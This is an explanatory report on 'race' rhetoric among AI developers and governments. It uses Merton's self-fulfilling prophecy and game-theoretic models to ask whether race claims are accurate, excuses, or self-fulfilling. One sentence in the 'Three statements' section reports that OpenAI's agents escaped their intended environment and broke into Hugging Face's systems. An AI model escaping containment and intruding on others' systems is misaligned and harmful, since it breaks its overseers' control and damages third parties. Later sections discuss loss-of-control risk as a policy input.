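# Race rhetoric among AI developers: accurate report, justification or self-fulfilling belief

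## What developers and officials say about an AI race, and three ways to read it

Race rhetoric in artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim, made in public or in private, that a company or country must develop the technology fast because its rivals will not stop. Heads of AI companies, investors and cabinet members make this claim. They mostly mean frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them see the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable intellectual work. Critics and defenders disagree about whether race claims describe the situation, excuse it or help to produce it.

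According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Americans began worrying about losing an AI race to China in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Biden administration responded in 2022 by restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but concluded that American companies needed fewer rules.

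### Three statements

On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) contrasts his remark with a week of alarm inside AI companies. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which its leaders linked to the arrival of AGI. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Two days before Bessent spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

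Pachocki was writing about the speed of AI development, whereas Bessent was talking about a pause. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covered in July. That September, Anthropic's chief executive used the same term in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that under pacing, "Progress will still seem fast" (Amodei, 2026). A good argument that the United States cannot pause therefore does not necessarily rule out pacing. How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead and how quickly others are closing it.

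Bessent's remark was consistent with his other statements. In May he called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By November he was describing a US-China dialogue on superintelligence that included exchanges on model testing and communication about serious incidents but no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). So he accepts that rivals can agree on some things. He seems to think that a lead comes first and gives the other side a reason to talk.

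The second statement comes from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, which begins "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan describes the prize as having the largest "AI ecosystem", and with it the power to set global standards, and compares the contest to the space race. Three paragraphs later it calls for an end to "unnecessary regulatory barriers". The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* opens in nearly the same way, but promises the winner "economic and security benefits" instead of the plan's "economic and military benefits". Companies and trade groups also used the language of a race when they welcomed the plan. One of them, quoted in The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), spoke of "this critical technological race".

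The plan and Bessent's remark rest on different reasoning. Bessent says the country has no choice because the Chinese are unwilling to pause. The plan describes a contest worth winning for its own sake. Someone who holds the plan's view would presumably keep going even if China stopped, since China would then be easier to beat.

The third statement comes from Anthropic and concerns other companies. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contained a pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless the company could be certain of its safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also included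 the argument in the new policy, and it remains in the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argues there that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on without them, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Unusually for a race claim, Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it "looks likely enough" to prepare for, which means it changed a present commitment because of a forecast.

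### Companies against each other, and the United States against China

On the day Bessent spoke about China, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He also spoke of a race, but one between OpenAI and Anthropic, Curi and colleagues reported. The race among companies is separate from the national race, in which two states compete for economic and military advantage and neither can impose a rule on the other. Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and several of the leading ones answer to the same government.

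Speakers often treat the race between companies and the race between countries as one. Fortune (2026), reporting on the July petition, described two obstacles to a slowdown. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and a pause would, according to a long-held belief, give China an advantage. Each obstacle calls for a different remedy. A federal rule that bound every American developer could remove the first but not the second. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could remove the second, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other up to whatever limit it allowed. When a company cites China to justify its speed, its closest competitor may therefore be American.

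Public debate in September 2026 separated the national race from the company race. After several heads of AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown, President Trump responded by invoking the national race: "Whoever wins AI, wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks addressed the company race and denied that it constrained anyone. If the companies' unreleased models frightened them, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports both replies. Bessent had said that the country could not pause, but little more than a week later he said that companies could stop at any time, according to the headline of Talk Radio 1190's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026).

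These positions are consistent only if competition forces a country to keep developing AI but leaves its companies free to pause. That is harder to maintain than it looks, because the country's progress in AI is mostly the progress of its companies. If all of them used the freedom that Sacks and Bessent grant them, the result would be the pause that Bessent ruled out.

### Report, justification and self-fulfilling belief

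A race claim may be an accurate report of incentives. On this reading, if one party slowed down, its rivals would carry on and it would lose something that matters, so the speaker is describing a trap. Axios used the term "prisoner's dilemma", which is one such trap. In it, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

Talk of a race may instead be a way to justify choices the speaker made for other reasons, such as revenue, prestige or a wish for lighter regulation. The speaker may still believe the justification, because people can rationalise without noticing it.

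Or the claim may be a self-fulfilling belief, one that is false or unsettled at first and becomes true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton named this idea and gave its best-known example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal weakens it, and the lengthening queue persuades more depositors to join until the bank fails. Merton defined such a prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour which makes it come true. He also described a "reign of error", in which the person who spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along.

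Merton himself extended the idea to international rivalry. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring war about. The AI version follows the causal steps that Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, laid out for the general case:

1. US officials believe that Chinese developers will not slow down.
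2. US officials therefore push American developers to go faster.
3. Because of that push, Chinese developers do not slow down.

The third step matters most, because if Chinese developers would have kept up their speed anyway, the belief in the first step was simply correct. Biggs therefore asks whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. He also prefers to call the starting belief "false or arbitrary", because sometimes no fact makes it true or false. In his example, police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was violent to begin with, but one can ask whether it would have gone home if the police had held off. There could also be no answer to whether China "will pause", if its decision depends on what the United States does.

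Biggs's counterfactual also helps to identify justifications. Merton applied his idea mainly to racial discrimination in the United States, where white people who thought Black people inferior gave them worse schooling and then cited the results as evidence. Biggs doubts that the belief caused the worse schooling. He suspects that it was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, and asks whether white people who gave up the belief would have paid for equal schools. A similar question can be asked of someone who makes a race claim: what would they do if they became convinced that the rival was ready to slow down? If they would carry on at full speed, the claim was a justification. If they would slow down too, it was a real motive, and the remaining question is whether the rival's readiness depends on the speaker's conduct.

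Biggs adds a condition that fits AI less well. He argues that in a true self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening and take their belief for a mere observation. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so he counts it as a convention. Many people in AI companies likewise know that their expectations of one another help drive the race. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which suggests he knows that each company's speed is part of the others' reason for hurrying. For judging race claims, the important question is whether belief in a race helps cause one, even if the participants recognize that it does.

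Talk of a race also does not always intensify it. Merton mentioned in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. A warning that companies are racing towards disaster could prove to be one if it led them to agree on limits, which is clearly what Gao and the other signatories hoped for.

### Why one statement can be all three

The depositors in Merton's parable show how the readings combine. The first man in the queue sincerely believes the bank is failing, but he is wrong. A woman who sees the crowd and joins it on the second day is right that the bank is failing, but only because the others acted on the rumour. A race claim can likewise be false in 2017 and true in 2026, so its truth depends partly on when it is made.

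A company with money at stake can still describe its competitors correctly, but its self-interest is a reason to check its claims more carefully. Suspicion about motives evidently falls on those who want to slow down as well as those who want to hurry. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but also that his company was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks went further and called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect an early leader from newer competitors. An article in Transformer that is hostile to the story of a race with China grants that some who tell it are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want government contracts or looser regulation.

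Anthropic's policy shows how an honest statement might also help bring about the condition it describes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use the policy change "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". If they did, the situation that had "not yet arisen" would be closer, and Anthropic's forecast would look more accurate than it was.

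A comparable report about the national race comes from Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference there when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told one gathering that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This secondhand remark from one person suggests how an American sentence could affect Chinese policy, but it doesn't show whether any policy changed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-authored the research behind Transformer's article, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

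### What depends on the answer

If a race claim is accurate, persuasion will not help much, because the rivals understand their position and are responding sensibly. Someone has to change the incentives. Fortune reported that the companies asked for this in July 2026, seeking neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. If the claim is self-fulfilling, each side's expectations of the other have to change, through better information about the rival's plans, more careful language or a visible first step. If the claim is a justification, neither remedy will do much, because the speaker's real reasons would remain even if the rival withdrew.

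A government that misjudges whether there is a race could do harm either way. If it dismissed a real race, it might slow its own developers and leave the lead to less careful ones, which is the outcome Anthropic's policy warns of. If it acted on a race that did not exist, it would spend money and give up safeguards, and would create a competitor by doing so.

Merton did not think that correcting a false belief was enough to undo its effects, and he was scathing about education campaigns. He trusted institutional change instead, and gave three examples: trade unions that had begun to admit Black workers, a Pittsburgh housing project where Black and white families lived together, and banking reform. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year did so around the time of the 1929 crash. After the government set up federal deposit insurance and passed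 other banking laws, the average fell to 28 a year over the next twelve years. Deposit insurance changed both incentives and expectations, because depositors whose savings are safe even if the bank fails don't need to join a run or wonder whether their neighbours will.

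## Taking the claim apart and testing whether speed pays

The argument "We must move fast because they will not stop" holds only if several separate things are true. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, found four theses in the usual case for an American race to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The first is that AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have such an AI. The third is that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that racing for it remains the best policy after other countries have reacted. Advocates of racing usually argue about the fourth thesis and take the rest for granted, and they commonly add that China would race anyway.

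Race claims between companies rest on similar assumptions, with markets and investors in place of world domination. Six premises cover both kinds:

1. The rival seeks the same prize. A competitor that wants to sell cheap, specialised tools isn't racing anyone to superintelligence, however fast it works.
2. The rival will continue whatever the speaker does. Some rivals hurry only because the speaker does.
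3. Coming second is very costly. The runner-up might lose everything, or might copy the winner a few months later for less money.
4. The speaker's own speed changes who comes first. Extra speed achieves little for a side that is far ahead or far behind.
5. The gain from going faster exceeds the risk it adds. A slightly better chance of winning may not be worth a noticeably higher chance of a disaster that ruins both sides.
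6. No agreement is available. If both sides could verify a slowdown, racing would have to beat that option too.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. If a rival can steal AI research in the same way, speeding up the American project also speeds up the rival's and does little to decide who comes first. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition with China is real but questions other parts of Washington's thinking, including the belief that whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage.

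### "Not first" and "not even if you do"

The second premise, "they will not stop," may mean that the rival will not stop first, or that it will not stop even if the speaker does. Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" fits either meaning, but only the second makes American restraint pointless.

Two heads of AI companies have described themselves in the weaker sense. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If every company is like these two, each can truthfully complain that its rivals will not stop first, and all will keep going even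 though they would rather stop together.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same rate until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once that risk is high compared with the profit from another step, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second. If they are very slow to learn it, neither may ever stop.

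They then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When the suspicion is strong, two rational firms race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and only strong trust makes an endless race unlikely. Mistaking a rival that will not stop first for one that will not stop even if the other firm does can be as dangerous as facing a rival that never stops. Better monitoring does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, which undermines an early stop that would otherwise have held.

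### One payoff table and three games

Whether speed helps depends on what each side gets in four situations. Each cell in the table below lists the speaker's payoff first and the rival's second. If both sides pace, each gets 4. If one races alone, it gets T and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets P.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker paces | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| Speaker races | T, 0 | P, P |

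Two comparisons settle what the speaker should do. If the rival paces, racing is better when T is above 4. If the rival races, racing is better when P is above 0. Different values of T and P produce different games from the same table:

| T | P | Best choice if the rival paces | Best choice if the rival races | Name of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Race (5 beats 4) | Race (2 beats 0) | Prisoner's dilemma |
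| 3 | 2 | Pace (4 beats 3) | Race (2 beats 0) | Assurance game |
| 3 | −1 | Pace (4 beats 3) | Pace (0 beats −1) | Harmony game |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 2 each, though they could have had 4 each by stopping. "They will not stop" is true here in its strong sense, and it is just as true of the speaker. Promises don't help in a single round, because each side gains by breaking them. To avoid this outcome, the two sides need penalties for cheating that bring T below 4.

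An assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, has two stable outcomes. If both sides pace, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds if both race. The better choice depends on p, the probability that the rival will pace. Pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the speaker should pace if p is above two thirds. The general threshold is P/(4 − T + P). With P still at 2 but T at 3.9, the speaker would need to be 95% sure that the rival will pace. Racing can therefore be nearly as hard to escape in an assurance game as in a prisoner's dilemma, although evidence about the rival's conduct is a more important remedy than penalties.

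With T = 3 and P = −1, the speaker should pace, whether the rival races or paces. A claim that the rival is racing could then be accurate and still give the speaker no reason to hurry.

P could also be above 4, outside these three cases. Both sides would then rather race than pace together, which game theorists call deadlock. The White House's Action Plan treats the contest as worth winning for its own sake, so it fits deadlock better than any kind of trap.

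The table also helps interpret the two answers at the World Economic Forum. Preferring a world in which everyone slows down means only that 4 is better than P, which is true in all three games. Hassabis went further by saying he would advocate a pause if he knew the others would pause, which suggests that for him T is below 4. That is hard to reconcile with Axios's description of the companies' position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Amodei's worry about enforcement fits a dilemma more easily, but it would also make sense in an assurance game where each side had trouble checking on the other.

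### Beliefs that move T and P

T depends mostly on the size of the prize and the risk of losing control of the AI. Suppose that a side that races alone is certain to build the AI first, that a safe win is worth 6 to it, and that losing control is worth −4. If q is the chance of losing control, then T = 6(1 − q) − 4q, or 6 − 10q. A 10% chance gives T = 5, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma if P is 2. A 30% chance gives T = 3, which makes it an assurance game. The switch comes at 20%, where T = 4. Two people who agree about the rival and the prize can therefore disagree about whether to race only because one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 30%.

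*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out a general version. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Winning safely is worth W, and losing control is worth −D. Racing alone beats a joint pause only if the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The teacher considers nine times a conservative estimate, since disaster would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

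One commenter on the post replied that victory might be at least as good as disaster is bad, because the winner could shape the entire future according to its own values. A leader might also hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save his own life. The author answered that governments are not taking life extension into account but heads of AI companies very well might be. If so, a chief executive could have a T of 5 while the government, facing the same technology and the same rival, has a T of 3.

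The post's threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to come second, because a side racing alone has no rival to lose to. This is surprising, given how often race claims focus on losing. Fear of losing matters in the other column of the table, where the rival is already racing. The worse second place is, the further P lies above the 0 that a lone pacer gets. That fear can therefore make it sensible to race against a rival who is racing, but not against one who is pacing.

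P also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the post's main model it doesn't, because only the winner's AI matters and it is equally likely to escape control whether one side raced or two. A side facing a racer therefore loses nothing by racing too. If the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, each extra racer would add risk, and P could fall below 0. The author says in reply to another comment that pacing would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, over the whole upper range of risk. So a speaker who thinks any careless developer could cause a catastrophe has less reason than most to speed up in response to a careless rival.

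### Racing and having a reason to race

AI companies are plainly hurrying, but that does not prove that hurrying is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing aggressively where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and any of them who wants a prize is following a bad strategy.

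Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's risks, offers the Trojan horse as a way to remember the distinction. Several cities are each trying to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies haul in theirs. Each horse may hold treasure or hostile soldiers. A citizen who hears that other cities are hauling in horses learns that there is a race, but not whether their own city should bring one in.

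Grace argues that people use the existence of a race to justify endangering others, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume rivals are committed to winning. Even if developers behave as though they are in a race, neither justification holds unless the incentives reward racing.

AI companies have thought hard about their own interests and are spending enormous sums, so their behaviour is probably at least some evidence that speed benefits them. But in a 2023 essay for Time, Grace pointed out that a player's payoffs can differ from society's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and money. Anyone who makes a race claim should therefore specify whose payoffs they mean. When an executive says "we" will lose, the losers may be shareholders, while everyone bears the risk of going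 faster.

The same essay compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob might, and he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob. He may be right about Bob, but he ignores the strain that his own sprint puts on the ice.

### What the formal models assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of how far competitors in an AI race would cut safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's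 success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability ranges from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the winner and cutting safety gains little. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster with n teams and enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

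In this model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know each other's capability. The most capable team always wins, but it lowers its safety just enough to discourage the team behind. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, two bitter enemies with μ = 1 face a 67% chance of disaster instead of 50%. With half the enmity, the chance is 42% instead of zero.

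Armstrong and colleagues assume, however, that somebody will build the AI and that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can offer to slow down, watch the others and respond. Their model shows how dangerous a race becomes, but it can't show that racing is better than a joint slowdown.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds those responses and reaches a different conclusion about information. In the model, two firms that care only about profit continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it grows more likely as that gap widens. At low levels of risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm wants to abandon. At moderate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high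 levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace without a government requiring it.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more attractive. The two results on information are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that a rival is close behind can frighten a leader whose only possible response is to cut safety, whereas observing a rival's actions continuously lets each side reward restraint and respond to cheating. For a race claim, it therefore matters whether the speaker only knows where the rival stands or could also tell if the rival slowed down.

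Faster safety research also helps. Fudenberg and Koh find that it widens the range of conditions in which firms pace themselves instead of racing. But even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough.

#### When a country would pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries rather than companies. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does there is a 15% chance of losing control. The harm from losing control, C, can exceed the value of a safe win, a possibility Armstrong and colleagues ruled out. The other variables are the gap between the two states, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

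The formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. If C is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in an assurance game. Above that range, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less dependable advantage.

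An uneven contest can have an outcome that the symmetrical payoff table leaves out. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win, the leader does best to pause even if its rival races, while the state behind does best to race even if the leader pauses. The leader already has the better odds, so racing would mostly add risk, whereas the other state needs a gamble to catch up. It is therefore hard to argue both that a country is well ahead and that it has no choice but to hurry. The leader's restraint also might not stop the rival from racing.

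The 15% figure rests on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a very bad outcome, but those responses don't imply any particular average. The paper's "moratorium" is also milder than the word suggests, because one state still wins in the end when both pause. In the model, this delay removes all risk of disaster, and a pause that reduced the risk only slightly would be less attractive.

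Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but they think it is growing as concern about losing control spreads. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. It shows that people are worried, but it is weaker evidence of how today's governments weigh the risk of disaster against losing a lead, especially since the Trump administration has made removing regulation part of its plan to win.

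#### The case for racing, on its own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions that they find in the case for racing: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational actors that care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

If the advantage is decisive, a nuclear-armed rival will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack before it is complete. The United States could avoid that danger only if the rival failed to grasp what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it might win. If the rival did not grasp the stakes, there would be no race to join. A project that needs so many chips and so much power could not plausibly stay secret. And the rival would think it might win only if the race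 were so close that it left no time for safety. Progress fast enough to overwhelm every other military would also be the hardest kind to control. Whoever controlled the system at home would have the same overwhelming advantage over the country's courts, legislature and voters.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that two such states are in a trust dilemma. Their payoffs, read in the way that matches their definition, are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Since racing alone pays far less than holding back together, each state will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

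Their own example shows how much depends on that trust. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, which leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. If the United States cares only about survival, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of China building one at 5%, it would hold back. The decision therefore depends on whether the rival would go ahead regardless, which is the second premise on the list.

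The argument depends heavily on the assumption that states mainly want to survive, because that assumption keeps the value of winning low. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake, which is the goal in the Action Plan, would put T much higher. The argument also gives little reason to oppose US leadership in ordinary commercial AI, as Katzke and Futerman recognise. They distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence and object only to the race.

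### How a decisive lead or a low risk restores the dilemma

Defenders of racing reply that the prize is too large and cheating too easy for restraint to last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind", which would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes along with Aschenbrenner, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can keep a nuclear bomb unused as a deterrent, but Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe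 but fear the other side's success more.

Fear of a rival's success gives a side a reason to race if its opponent is racing or may be. That fear alone produces an assurance game. Ash's point about secrecy is stronger, because if a rival could build superintelligence undetected, no one could be confident enough to pace. Both sides would then race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the cause would be poor verification, so better inspection could change the outcome. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would want to race even if it knew for certain that the other was pacing.

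A true dilemma needs a high T. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, gives the exact condition for this in its model. Each of two countries develops AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of coming first. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller.

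The formula combines three of the premises: how much worse it is to come second than first (A − B), how much speed affects who wins (0.5 − x) and the added risk to both countries (c). Suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. If a country that holds back has a 30% chance of winning, the two countries are in a dilemma whenever c is below 2. If holding back reduces its chance only to 45%, the limit falls to 0.5. So even a large prize may not create a dilemma if extra speed barely affects who wins it.

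Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the returns from ordinary progress then matter more than the final prize. People who expect AGI very soon should therefore find the dilemma harder to escape. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later work for RAND, Root (2026) finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation when the model includes them.

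Experts disagree about nearly every quantity in these formulas, starting with the value of a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would bring complete domination over the losers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear superintelligence could find and destroy a country's nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missiles, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. Mateusz notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will. Those wars show that a large advantage isn't always decisive, but they don't settle the question, because no country has ever had the kind of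 advantage that advocates of racing have in mind.

The chance of losing control is just as uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They were forecasting that such systems would exist, not that they would cause a catastrophe. Neither figure measures how much of the risk comes from speed. If a superintelligence built slowly would be nearly as dangerous as one built quickly, slowing down adds little safety and c is small. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their results. They also allow for a second-mover advantage, in which the country that comes second benefits from the first one's efforts. If that advantage were large enough, A − B would be negative and neither side would have a reason to hurry.

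The case for racing depends on the prize being large and the risk being small. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two tend to rise together, because only very rapid progress could produce a decisive lead, and such progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. The opposite combination, a small prize with a large risk, arises more easily. Mateusz observes that an AI might be able to destabilise civilisation without being reliable enough for any government to use against its rivals.

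## Checking what the supposed rivals are doing

A claim to be in a race describes a rival, so anyone can check part of it without deciding whether the speaker is sincere. Useful evidence includes the rival's stated goals, money, computing power, direction from its government and responses to what others do.

All five kinds of evidence can mislead. A chief executive who is raising money has a reason to announce a grand goal, and a government may have a reason to leave one out of a public document. Spending is harder to fake, but a company can't spend money on chips that sellers aren't allowed to ship to it. Computing power, usually called compute, shows what a developer could build, but the same chips can train a frontier model or answer shoppers' questions. A government can praise a technology for years without committing serious resources to it. Responses are the best evidence of racing,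 because a racer speeds up because of someone else and usually gives something up for it, such as time for safety tests.

It also matters what a rival is racing to build. According to the defence publisher Janes, China's current Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, especially unmanned and autonomous systems. China could race hard to build those systems and care little about AGI.

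### General AI in China's official plans

China's most detailed plan for AI, the "AI+" initiative, focuses on getting people to use it. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, with details on crop breeding, elder care and bidding for public contracts. As Transformer points out, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It does support new model architectures, Chinese AI chips and "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", which are closer to the concerns of frontier developers. These would help anyone who wanted to build AGI, but a country would also need them to put AI agents in every office.

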